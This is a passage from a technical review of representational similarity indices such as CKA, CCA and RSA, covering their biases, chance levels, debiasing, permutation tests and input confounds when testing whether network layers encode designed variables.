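The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. When image classifiers learned the colour, texture and shape of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature. ResNets, whose extra connections let information skip layers, favoured shape even though they learned it last. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended with a slight bias towards hard features. An experimenter therefore can't assume which direction the bias takes and correct for it.

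Part of the gap comes instead from how the network computes a hard feature. It can build the feature from simpler pieces in several ways, which give the layer different geometries. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of x and y is true" as "x or y, but not both", or as "x without y, or y without x". The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance due to the inputs relevant to it. Some of the variance that seems to be missing from a designed variable may therefore belong to the intermediate steps the network uses to compute it.

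These biases also affect comparisons between networks. In RSA with Euclidean distances and the Pearson correlation, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones. In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues compared a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one. By RSA, the network trained on both closely resembled those trained on only the easy feature and differed greatly from those trained on only the hard one. The networks were small, with five trained for each combination of features, but the result is informative because the researchers knew exactly what each network computed.

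### One dominant component in wide and deep networks

Large image classifiers provide an extreme case. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within each network. In the wider and deeper networks, a long run of layers, mostly in the later part of the network, had very high CKA with one another. These layers formed a bright square on a heatmap, which the researchers named the block structure.

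The block depended on the network's size relative to its training set. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on fewer images, narrower networks developed it too. When they repeated the training of deep and wide networks, the block appeared in every run, though its exact size and position varied. It also appeared in networks without skip connections.

The researchers traced the block to the first principal component. In layers inside the block, this component accounted for most of the variance and passed from layer to layer nearly unchanged. When two layers each have almost all their variance in one component, CKA between them is approximately the squared correlation between those two components, regardless of the other directions. When the researchers removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost vanished.

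High CKA within the block did indicate layers that were adding little, since the researchers could delete some of them with little loss of accuracy. But the block would be a poor place to look for a designed variable. For any single variable z, CKA with a layer in the block is close to the squared correlation between z and the dominant component. A plot of CKA with z across the layers would therefore be almost flat there, even if z appeared or disappeared in a lower-variance direction.

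The representations in the block were also unique to each network, while those outside it were often similar across networks. Two training runs could therefore get different CKA scores for z because their dominant components differed, even if a probe could decode z equally well from both.

### One extreme example

A dominant component may reflect only a few of the examples. According to a 2022 follow-up by Nguyen and others, the block came from a small number of images with similar characteristics. A short calculation shows how even one example can have this effect.

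If a unit outputs a large number c for one of n examples and 0 for all the others, its variance is about c²/n. The variance grows with the square of c, so a sufficiently extreme example can outweigh any number of ordinary ones.

Now consider two networks. Network P has a unit for the designed variable z, and network Q has a unit for another variable, w, which is independent of z. Both also have the unit o. Let z and w have a variance of 1, and let the first example have average values of both, so that o is uncorrelated with them. Then:

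CKA(P, Q) = s² / (1 + s²)

CKA(P, z) = 1 / √(1 + s²)

By symmetry, CKA between Q and w is the same as between P and z. With 1,000 examples, the scores are:

| Output for the extreme example (c) | CKA between P and Q | CKA between P and z | Probe R² for z in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1 |

At c = 100, the two networks look almost identical under CKA, although they share only their response to one example in a thousand. Under CKA, P also appears to contain almost no information about z, even though it encodes z exactly.

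If the first example's value of z differs from the mean, the score against z instead tends to z₁²/((n − 1) × variance of z) as c grows, where z₁ is that example's centred value. For an example one standard deviation from the mean, the limit is 1/(n − 1), or about 0.001 with 1,000 examples.

The limit can also be very high. Suppose the simulation becomes unstable in one episode and the cart's recorded position grows enormous. If that example alone accounts for 90% of the sum of squares of z, the limit is about 0.9, and a layer that reacts strongly to the broken episode scores 0.9 even if it doesn't respond to the cart's position anywhere else. A linear probe has the same problem if the researcher scores it on the same data. Because the variables are designed, researchers can easily check for broken episodes before computing anything.

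### Moving a subset of the examples

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They compare a layer with a copy of itself in which some examples have moved. A set S of the examples, making up a fraction ρ of the total, stays where it is, and all the others shift by the same distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to:

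ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the mean of S) / (mean squared length of all examples) × √PR

Lengths are distances from the layer's overall mean. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², an effective number of dimensions. It equals p if all p directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it.

The formula follows from the same reasoning as for one extreme example. After a large enough shift, the copy's similarity matrix reflects only which examples moved. CKA then measures how strongly the original activations differ between the examples that moved and those that stayed. Nothing else in the copy affects the limit, so the formula also holds when the designed variables Z replace the original layer, and it then gives the score of Z against any layer in which such a shift dominates.

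A single outlier is the case where S contains one example. After centring, moving that example one way is the same as moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 examples, an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, and a participation ratio of 50, the limit is √50/9,999, or about 0.0007, so two layers that agree exactly on 9,999 examples would appear to have almost nothing in common.

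Davari and colleagues say that the factors other than ρ/(1 − ρ) will be small in practice, partly because most training includes weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. The weight decay argument is weak because shrinking all the activations shrinks the numerator and denominator of the ratio equally. The conclusion about outliers doesn't depend on it, because for a typical example the ratio is about 1, and √PR is far smaller than the number of examples in most data sets.

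Moving a whole group of examples can also lower CKA a lot, even without outliers. The researchers consider two groups of examples that a flat boundary separates, such as two classes. One group can slide any distance parallel to the boundary without changing which side any example is on or how close it is to the boundary, so the same linear classifier works just as well before and after. Suppose a layer has ten independent directions of equal variance, one of which is a binary variable that is equally often 1 and −1. If all the examples with a value of 1 slide far along one of the other directions, CKA with the original layer approaches 1/√10, or about 0.32. A linear probe can still read every variable perfectly, because it can use the binary variable to subtract the shift.

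A trained network could contain shifts like these without any change in its behaviour, because a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's incoming weights are at right angles to the shift's direction. Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that changes a network to raise or lower its CKA scores. They could alter the scores heavily in either direction without significantly changing the networks' behaviour, and they used the procedure to revisit earlier findings by Kornblith and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues. They also cite a 2021 study by Ding and others, in which CKA barely changed after deletions that clearly reduced probe accuracy.

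The theorem describes a limit, so it shows what is possible with CKA rather than what usually happens. The deliberate manipulation also shows only what is possible, because ordinary training does not optimise CKA. The block structure is better evidence that this matters in practice, because nobody designed it.

The simplest check for outliers is to rank the examples by their squared distance from the layer's mean, remove the top few, and see whether the score changes. Using RSA with rank correlation also reduces the risk, since one example among 1,000 takes part in only 0.2% of the pairs, and ranking prevents very large distances from giving those pairs extra weight. RBF CKA should also resist a single outlier if its bandwidth follows the median distance, because a very distant example then has a similarity of about 0 to every other, however far away it is, and the remaining similarities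 hardly change. This does not protect against large groups that move apart, and Davari and colleagues report that many of the problems they observed also seem to affect the RBF kernel.

### What a score near 1 guarantees

Most of these examples involve low scores for layers that hold the variables. A defender of CKA can reply that high scores are more trustworthy. *Contravariance Theory* supports this reply, since high linear CKA between two representations implies that one fits the other well, both after a rotation and a change of scale and under ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). A good linear fit does not imply high CKA, because copying or rescaling a layer's units can lower CKA without spoiling the fit. For RSA, the paper proves that two networks can predict each other perfectly and still score below 1.

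If a layer only copies and rescales d independent designed variables, its CKA with the standardised variables is at least 1/√d, or 0.32 for ten variables, whatever the mixture of scales. Adding noise removes this lower bound, as layer B shows.

For high scores, the guarantee takes a simple form. Let Rⱼ² be the R² of a linear probe for the j-th principal component of Z, and let μⱼ be the variance of that component. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice to the formula for CKA gives:

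(μ₁²R₁² + μ₂²R₂² + …) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …) ≥ CKA²

The left side is a weighted average of the probes' scores. If the designed variables are uncorrelated, the components are the variables themselves. So a CKA of 0.99 guarantees an average R² of at least 0.98, but that average weights each variable by the square of its variance.

Layer C can therefore score 0.9999 without contradicting the guarantee. In raw units, z₁ has a weight of 10,000 and z₂ has a weight of 1, so the weighted average is 10,000/10,001 if the probe for z₁ is perfect and the probe for z₂ is useless. Only a CKA above 0.99995 would rule out the complete absence of z₂.

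Standardising the designed variables makes the guarantee far more useful. If they are also uncorrelated, every variable has the same weight, and the R² for any one of them is at least 1 − d(1 − CKA²). The experimenter can then work out how high a score has to be:

| Number of variables (d) | CKA above which no variable can be absent | CKA that guarantees an R² of 0.9 for every variable |
|---|---|---|
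| 2 | 0.707 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |

The thresholds for absence cannot be lower, because a layer that copies all but one of the variables and contains nothing else scores exactly at the threshold. The probes in this guarantee are fitted and scored on the same examples used to compute CKA, so the guarantee does not extend to new examples.

A real layer's CKA will rarely be high enough for the guarantee to be informative, because nearly all the layer's high-variance directions would have to encode designed variables. In the estimate based on the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, CKA with the easy and hard features was about 0.77. With two variables, this guarantees only that the R² for the hard feature is at least about 0.2, although the network had learned that feature perfectly.

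*Contravariance Theory* also proposes a correction for comparisons between networks. It keeps one copy of each unit that the task requires and scales these units to the same length before computing the index. Under the paper's conditions, a perfect linear fit between two networks at two successive layers then guarantees a perfect score. The correction requires knowing which units the task needs, which is difficult in a trained network. An experimenter who already has the designed variables can get the scores on the left side of the inequality directly by fitting the probes.

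## Scores expected by chance

The scores for layers A, B and C were calculated for an unlimited number of examples. With a limited number, even a layer unrelated to the designed variables scores above zero, because some of its units correlate with them by accident. This chance level can exceed 0.5 for CCA in an ordinary experiment. It is usually tiny for CKA with one designed variable, but many layers that hold the variable also have tiny scores.

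### CCA on the examples used to fit it

Suppose a layer has p units and a designed variable z is unrelated to it, with both measured on n examples. After centring, the n values of z or of any unit sum to zero, so they can vary in only n − 1 independent directions. Least squares splits z into a part that the p units can reproduce and a part at right angles to all of them. R² is the squared length of the first part divided by the squared length of z.

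If z is unrelated to the layer, none of the n − 1 directions is special. Each holds 1/(n − 1) of the squared length of z on average, and the units cover p of them, so:

chance R² = p / (n − 1)

With 512 units and 1,000 examples, the expected R² for an unrelated variable z is 512/999, or 0.51. Mean CCA is the square root of R², or about 0.72, which many readers would take for a fairly strong relationship. R² hardly varies from one unrelated variable to the next, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 if z is Gaussian.

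If the layer is at least as wide as Z, adding designed variables does not change the chance level of mean squared CCA, because the index averages the R² values of the whitened variables. SVCCA has a lower chance level because it keeps fewer directions. If it keeps 25 components of the layer, chance R² with one variable is 25/999, or 0.025.

Chance also inflates the scores of layers that hold some information. If the units truly explain 20% of the variance of z, least squares will also fit about 51% of the remaining 80% by chance, giving an R² of about 0.61. Adjusted R² corrects for this by subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus that level, which here gives (0.61 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.2. It becomes very unreliable as p approaches n − 1, because the divisor approaches zero.

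### As many units as examples

Chance R² reaches 1 when the number of units, p, reaches n − 1, where n is the number of examples. Kornblith and colleagues raised this problem with very wide layers as an objection to invariance to invertible linear maps. They proved in their Theorem 1 that if two layers X and Y have n examples, p units and rank n, any index s with this invariance gives s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

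The proof constructs a map from one layer to the other:

1. X has n independent rows, each with p entries. Add p − n rows at right angles to them, which makes a square, invertible matrix X′.
2. Extend Y to a square, invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y. The index ignores invertible maps such as A, so it must give both layers the same score.

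Centring a layer lowers its maximum rank to n − 1, so the problem starts at n − 1 units for centred layers, as the formula for chance R² implies.

Layers this wide are common in image networks. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 outputs, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that an index might need more examples than the network trained on. This objection is weaker for data from a simulator, which can easily produce new examples.

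### Scoring on held-out examples

Measuring the correlation on held-out examples solves this problem, because an accidental correlation in the fitting examples is not expected to recur in new ones. The held-out correlation for an unrelated layer averages zero.

Held-out R² also penalises the errors that the accidental fit introduces. For an unrelated layer with Gaussian units, it averages about −p/(n − p − 2), where n is now the number of examples used for fitting. With 512 units and 1,000 fitting examples, that is about −1.1, so the probe's squared error is roughly twice that of always predicting the mean.

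This protects against false positives but can hide a real signal. Under the same conditions, a layer that truly explains 20% of the variance of z has a held-out R² of about −0.6. An experimenter who gets a negative score should therefore add examples or penalise large weights before concluding that the variable is absent. A layer that encodes z exactly avoids this problem, since least squares finds the right weights whenever there are more examples than units.

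When a layer has more units than there are fitting examples, infinitely many sets of probe weights fit the data perfectly. Software usually picks the smallest weights, or applies a penalty that favours small ones. A probe fitted this way is not invariant to linear maps, so Theorem 1 does not apply, and the probe's held-out score can distinguish a good layer from noise. The probe may still miss a variable in a low-variance direction.

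Ordinary least squares does worst when the number of fitting examples is close to the number of units, called the interpolation threshold. With 600 fitting examples and 512 units, an unrelated layer's held-out R² averages about −6.

Network training has a similar threshold. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy data sets from the same source and measured how similar their hidden layers became. In every setting they tried, cleaner training data led to more similar layers. Similarity varied less regularly with training set size and was lowest near the interpolation threshold.

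They derived the pattern exactly for a simple two-layer linear network. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variance of the true weights with that of the noise. With α above 1, the correlation between the two networks' learned directions is:

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

At an SNR of 1, ρ is 0.8 for α = 5, 0.5 for α = 2 and 0.09 for α = 1.1. The formula assumes that the inputs in both data sets have the same principal components, but it also agreed with simulations that didn't make that assumption.

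Low similarity of this kind is a real difference between networks, so no correction to the index should remove it. An experimenter comparing two networks trained in a noisy simulator could mistake it for evidence that the designed variables are hard to learn. Umar and Laio used a measure based on which examples are nearest neighbours, because they considered CKA and SVCCA unsuitable for strongly curved representations. Their results therefore do not show how far CKA would fall near the threshold.

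### The chance level of CKA

For one designed variable, CKA is Σ λᵢcᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²), where cᵢ is the correlation between z and the layer's i-th principal component. If z is unrelated to the layer, each cᵢ² averages 1/(n − 1), for the same reason as before. Substituting this gives:

chance CKA = √PR / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio of the layer, computed on the same examples. For 512 independent units of equal variance and 1,000 examples, it is about 339 instead of 512, because random sampling makes the measured variance larger in some directions than in others. Chance CKA is therefore about √339/999, or 0.018.

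CKA's chance score is far below CCA's 0.51, but CKA is no easier to interpret. If one of the 512 units is an exact copy of z, CKA on 1,000 examples is still only about 0.054, which is less than 0.04 above its score when the units carry no information about z.

With several designed variables, Z has a participation ratio too. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) gives the general formula:

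chance CKA = √(PR of X × PR of Z) / (n − 1)

Ten independent, standardised variables raise the chance level from 0.018 to about 0.058. Between two unrelated layers with 512 units each, it is 0.34.

The increase comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices. In a high-dimensional random layer, any two different examples are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is small compared with the dot product of an example with itself. Both matrices therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even though the layers are unrelated. For two random layers of 512 units and 1,000 examples, the diagonal of each matrix contributes 512/(512 + 1,000), or 0.34, of the sum of its squared entries, which is the same as the chance level.

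The table gives average scores for an unrelated layer of 512 independent Gaussian units with equal variance. In the held-out column, the number of examples is the number used for fitting.

| Examples | R² on the fitting examples | Held-out R² | CKA with one variable | CKA with another 512-unit layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.85 | −6.0 | 0.028 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | −1.1 | 0.018 | 0.34 |
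| 5,000 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

Trained layers usually have much lower participation ratios than this, and a lower ratio reduces the chance level of CKA. It does not affect the chance level of CCA, which weights every direction equally.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonals cause the inflation, the remedy is to leave them out:

1. Compute the two n × n similarity matrices and set their diagonal entries to zero.
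2. From each remaining entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2), and keep the diagonal at zero.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two matrices, add up the products and divide by n(n − 3). This is an unbiased estimate of HSIC.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the two matrices' scores against themselves, as in ordinary CKA.

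The result is debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1. *U-centering as subset ANOVA* (2026) proves that a matrix centred as in step 2 averages exactly zero over all orderings of the examples. Debiased CKA therefore averages exactly zero over all shuffles of the designed variables.

In the example with 512 units and 1,000 examples, debiasing lowers the unrelated layer's average score from 0.018 to 0. It lowers the score of the layer with an exact copy of z from about 0.054 to about 0.044, which is the score that layer would get with unlimited examples. Debiasing therefore corrects for chance but not for the 511 irrelevant directions.

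In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. An approximation they quote implies that ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. It would get close to 1 only if both matrices had far more columns than rows.

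They then compared two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at photographs, using fMRI scans for 720 images and magnetic recordings (MEG) for 1,854. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the matched fMRI scans than for the shuffled ones, and it did not differ between matched and shuffled MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was near zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the matched fMRI scans. It also showed a pattern known from earlier studies, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

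Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure that brain data share. I think the chance formula is a simpler explanation. Shuffling leaves both participation ratios unchanged, and the average score of shuffled data depends only on those ratios and the number of images. The formula would also explain why random numbers scored differently from shuffled brain data, even when the researchers matched the mean and standard deviation of every measurement. Brain measurements are correlated, which lowers their participation ratio, while the random columns were independent.

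### Recording only some of the units

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of examples, but a limited number of units causes a separate error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied what happens when a researcher records a random subset of a much larger population, as neuroscientists nearly always do. If Q is the number of recorded units on each side and γ is the participation ratio of the full population, debiased CKA is on average too low by a factor of about:

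1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

Suppose two populations have identical geometry with 300 equal dimensions, so their true CKA is 1. If a researcher records 200 units from each, the formula gives an average score of 0.40. The score is too low because the denominator compares each population with itself, so it includes each unit's product with itself and comes out too large. Chun and colleagues removed these products and got scores close to the true value, both in simulations and when they compared two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of a monkey's brain.

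Debiased CKA gives zero for random matrices of any width, and Murphy and colleagues concluded from this that it no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this independence holds only when the true similarity is zero. Their formula supports them, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

An experimenter with a simulated environment always has the complete list of designed variables and can usually record every unit in the layer. The extra correction is then unnecessary because there is no larger population to estimate. It also cannot be computed for a single designed variable, because it divides by Q(Q − 1), which is zero when Q is 1.

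The problem returns if the experimenter keeps only a random subset of units to save memory. Recording 50 units from a large layer with a participation ratio of 100 would reduce debiased CKA with one designed variable to about 58% of its value for the full layer. Two layers could therefore have different scores only because the experimenter kept more units from one than from the other.

### Why some bias remains

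Debiased CKA still has some bias. Its numerator and the two scores in its denominator are unbiased or nearly unbiased estimates, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Chun and colleagues found that this remaining bias was small in practice compared with the bias from recording few units.

Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so a better formula could not eliminate the bias. A standard statistical argument shows why. Suppose the examples come from a mixture of two sources. The average value of any estimator based on n examples is then a polynomial of degree at most n in the mixing proportion. CKA is generally not a polynomial in that proportion because it divides by a square root, so no estimator's average can equal CKA for every mixture.

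Xiong and colleagues therefore study a distance that avoids the division:

squared distance = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Z, Z) − 2 × HSIC(X, Z)

Each term has an unbiased estimate, so the total does too. The variance of the total's estimate has a proven upper bound. For a given number of recorded units, more examples tighten the bound at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. Neuroscientists, who have few examples and few neurons, can use the bound to decide which to collect more of.

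The distance is much less useful for testing recovery, because it depends on scale. Suppose z has a variance of 1 and a layer's only unit outputs 2z. The squared distance is 16 + 1 − 2 × 4, or 9. If the unit instead outputs unrelated noise with a variance of 1, the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 0, or 2. By this measure, the noise is closer to z than 2z is, even though 2z encodes z perfectly. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to scale may be undesirable and do not claim that their distance is better than other measures.

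### The permutation test

Held-out scoring and debiasing bring the average chance score to zero or below, but they don't show how far a score can stray from that average by luck. A permutation test does, and it works with any index:

1. Compute the index between the layer and the designed variables.
2. Shuffle the rows of Z and leave the layer alone. Each row of Z must stay intact, so that the designed variables keep their correlations with each other.
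3. Compute the index again, repeating every step that used Z, including the fitting of any weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count how many of the 1,000 scores, including the original, are at least as high as the original. That share is the p-value.

Shuffling works because it removes the association between two data sets while preserving the structure within each (*A General Framework for Association Analysis of Heterogeneous Data*, 2017). The shuffled scores therefore reflect the layer's actual width, participation ratio and outliers, and researchers don't have to assume that its units are Gaussian. Trying every possible order is impractical for more than about 15 examples, so researchers use a random selection of orders. For linear CKA, *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) gives formulas for the mean, variance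 and skewness of the chance scores, which allow an approximate test without shuffling.

The test can detect a variable even when the raw score is low. In the layer where one of 512 units copies z, CKA is only about 0.054, but shuffled scores average 0.018 with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the real score is roughly 30 standard deviations above chance. A high raw score can also be due to chance. An unrelated layer has an R² of 0.51 on the fitting examples, but its shuffled scores are just as high.

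RSA needs the test for a different reason. When RSA uses a Pearson correlation, its shuffled scores already average zero because it leaves out the diagonal. But 1,000 examples produce 499,500 pairs, and the usual p-value for a correlation treats those pairs as independent, which makes weak relationships look far more certain than they are. Shuffling the examples rather than the individual pairs avoids this.

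Shuffling individual moments from a simulator can make the p-value too small when successive moments resemble each other. Suppose 1,000 examples come from 20 episodes, and the designed variable is the pole's length, which is constant within an episode. The data contain only 20 independent values of the length, and any layer whose activity differs between episodes for some other reason could match them by accident. The experimenter should shuffle the lengths between whole episodes and also put whole episodes into the held-out set.

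The second mistake is to compute the index for many layers, or with several model matrices, and test only the best result. Each shuffle must then repeat the selection, so that the test compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

A small p-value is evidence of some association between the layer and the designed variables, which is a much weaker claim than recovery. With 50,000 independent examples, a unit's correlation of 0.03 with z would easily be statistically significant, although the unit explains less than 0.1% of the variance. An untrained network would often give a significant result too, since its activations depend on the same inputs as the designed variables.

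## Scores produced by the inputs rather than by learning

An untrained network can score far above chance if a designed variable correlates with something simple in the inputs, such as brightness, because random weights preserve that correlation.

### What an untrained network inherits

Suppose a simulator draws white balls of various sizes on a black background, and the designed variable z is the number of balls. Images with more balls are usually brighter, so suppose the correlation between z and total brightness is 0.8. Suppose also that brightness is the first principal component of the pixels and accounts for 60% of their variance, with the rest spread over many small directions unrelated to z. Linear CKA between the raw pixels and z is then about 0.8², or 0.64.

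A wide untrained layer scores about the same as the raw pixels. Multiplying the pixels by a large matrix of independent random weights roughly preserves the dot products between images, apart from a common factor, and linear CKA depends only on those dot products and ignores the factor. Many layers also set negative outputs to zero, which changes the dot products, but with Gaussian weights they still depend, on average, only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. With 1,000 images, shuffled scores would average about 0.002, so this untrained layer would easily pass a permutation test.

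As a control, the experimenter should compute the same index, on the same examples, for the raw inputs and for an untrained network of the same architecture. The untrained network is needed because the architecture alone can affect the score. For example, pooling layers average neighbouring positions, which preserves brightness and blurs detail. A wide untrained layer also computes many random nonlinear functions of the pixels, so a linear probe may recover variables from it that it could not recover from the pixels. The experimenter should average the untrained network's score over several random initialisations, including the one from which training started.

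This baseline tests whether training produced the association. It does not count against presence, which does not depend on training.

The gain over the baseline can also be misleading, because it can understate what training added. Suppose the untrained layer is simplified to a single unit for brightness, and training adds a second unit for the part of z that brightness doesn't predict. If the second unit has a tenth of the variance of the first, CKA with z rises only from 0.64 to 0.67, while the R² of a linear probe for z rises from 0.64 to 1.

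### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Networks that share inputs can also look similar to each other for this reason. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of two ResNets whose weights were dominated by random noise. On 20 photographs, CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a copy of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although the second pair should have much more in common. With so few photographs, sampling bias may have raised both scores.

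Their remedy is to subtract the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs explain. If K is the layer's matrix of pairwise similarities and K₀ is the same matrix computed from the raw inputs, then:

adjusted K = K − αK₀

α = (sum of the products of matching entries of K and K₀) / (sum of the squared entries of K₀)

This α makes the squared entries of the adjusted matrix as small as possible. The adjusted matrix may no longer be a possible set of dot products, so for CKA the researchers remove its negative eigenvalues and rescale the rest. For RSA, they adjust the tables of distances in the same way and then use rank correlation. The adjusted indices are still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. In the example with 20 photographs, adjustment lowered CKA to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which reversed their order.

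Cui and colleagues then ran four larger tests:

| Test | Index | Original | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs distinguished from random pairs | CKA | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| | RSA | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Share of small increases in weight noise detected across 19 kinds of image corruption | CKA | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| | RSA | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of training domains, images | CKA | 0.68 | 0.75 |
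| The same, text in four languages | CKA | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images | CKA | 0.139 | 0.145 |

For the test on random pairs, the researchers paired an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted a pair as distinguished if its similarity exceeded the 95% range for 50 pairs of random networks. The averages cover eight blocks of layers, and no index distinguished any pair in the last four. An average of 0.50 therefore means that adjusted CKA distinguished nearly every pair in the first four blocks. The researchers assumed that the trained networks were functionally similar in those blocks but did not measure this.

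The adjustment helped most with text. A language model fine-tuned on Russian had a surprisingly high CKA with the original model, which the researchers attribute to the Russian sentences they used as inputs. However, the correlation is based on a ranking of only four languages. The adjustment hardly helped to predict accuracy on corrupted images, and neither version of CKA predicted it well.

The method assumes that input similarity adds to the network's contribution, which is less plausible in deep layers. Cui and colleagues also say that ordinary CKA can be meaningful when all the comparisons use the same data set, and that input similarity is sometimes worth keeping.

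In a test of recovery, the input similarity matrix K₀ often reflects the variable being tested. If a moving cart accounts for nearly all the variation in a simulator's images, K₀ may be almost proportional to the similarity matrix of the cart's position. Subtracting K₀ to remove the confound would then remove the cart's position too. Comparing the score with that of an untrained network avoids this problem because it leaves the score intact.

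### The mimic effect and the modulation effect

An untrained baseline does not detect every confound. A network may learn to rely on one feature of its inputs and get a high score because a different feature has the same pattern of similarities. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the mimic effect. It uses "modulation effect" for a change in score when the stimuli change but the systems stay the same.

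A simple demonstration uses points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them (an RBF kernel), and in the other it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. With two clusters of 50 points centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two systems' similarity matrices are highly correlated, because points in different clusters differ in both distance and angle. With clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation is low, because the clusters are far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin.

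The researchers then produced the effect in trained networks. They fine-tuned one image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and trained others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the class. The ordinary network did not use the pixel. The pixel networks classified perfectly with it and near chance without it, so the two kinds of network relied on different features.

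The positions of the pixels determined the RSA scores. In one condition, an optimisation procedure chose ten positions whose pairwise distances had a rank correlation of over 0.9 with the ordinary network's distances between classes. On images with the pixel, networks trained with these positions were about as similar to the ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other. Networks trained with uncorrelated or negatively correlated positions scored much lower, although they classified just as well. On images without the pixel, all the pixel networks scored low.

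Two further experiments replaced the ordinary network with brain recordings. One used responses to 3,200 images in eight categories, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. A white patch of 5 × 5 pixels indicated the category. Networks that relied entirely on suitably placed patches matched the macaque data about as well as networks trained on natural images. The supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between them (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.38).

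Failing to find a difference does not show that the scores are equal, and this test compared only the 28 distances between eight categories. But when the researchers used all 3,200 images separately, the patch networks scored higher than the ordinary ones.

Real data sets don't contain patches placed to match a monkey's brain, so in the last experiment the researchers placed the pixels by hand, without using brain data. The positions followed the natural hierarchy of six categories, with animate things nearer to each other than to inanimate things, and faces nearer to each other than to bodies. Networks with these pixels matched human brain data about as well as ordinary networks did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.65), and networks with randomly placed pixels matched it less well. Real features such as colour and texture could plausibly follow the same hierarchy, since dogs resemble cats more than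 they resemble aeroplanes in many ways.

This makes the mimic effect plausible in existing studies but doesn't show that it occurred in any of them. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft, called both effects ubiquitous in current research, but the 2023 revision says the results cannot establish whether such confounds drive published findings. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version, argues that the confounds probably exist in data sets that researchers use.

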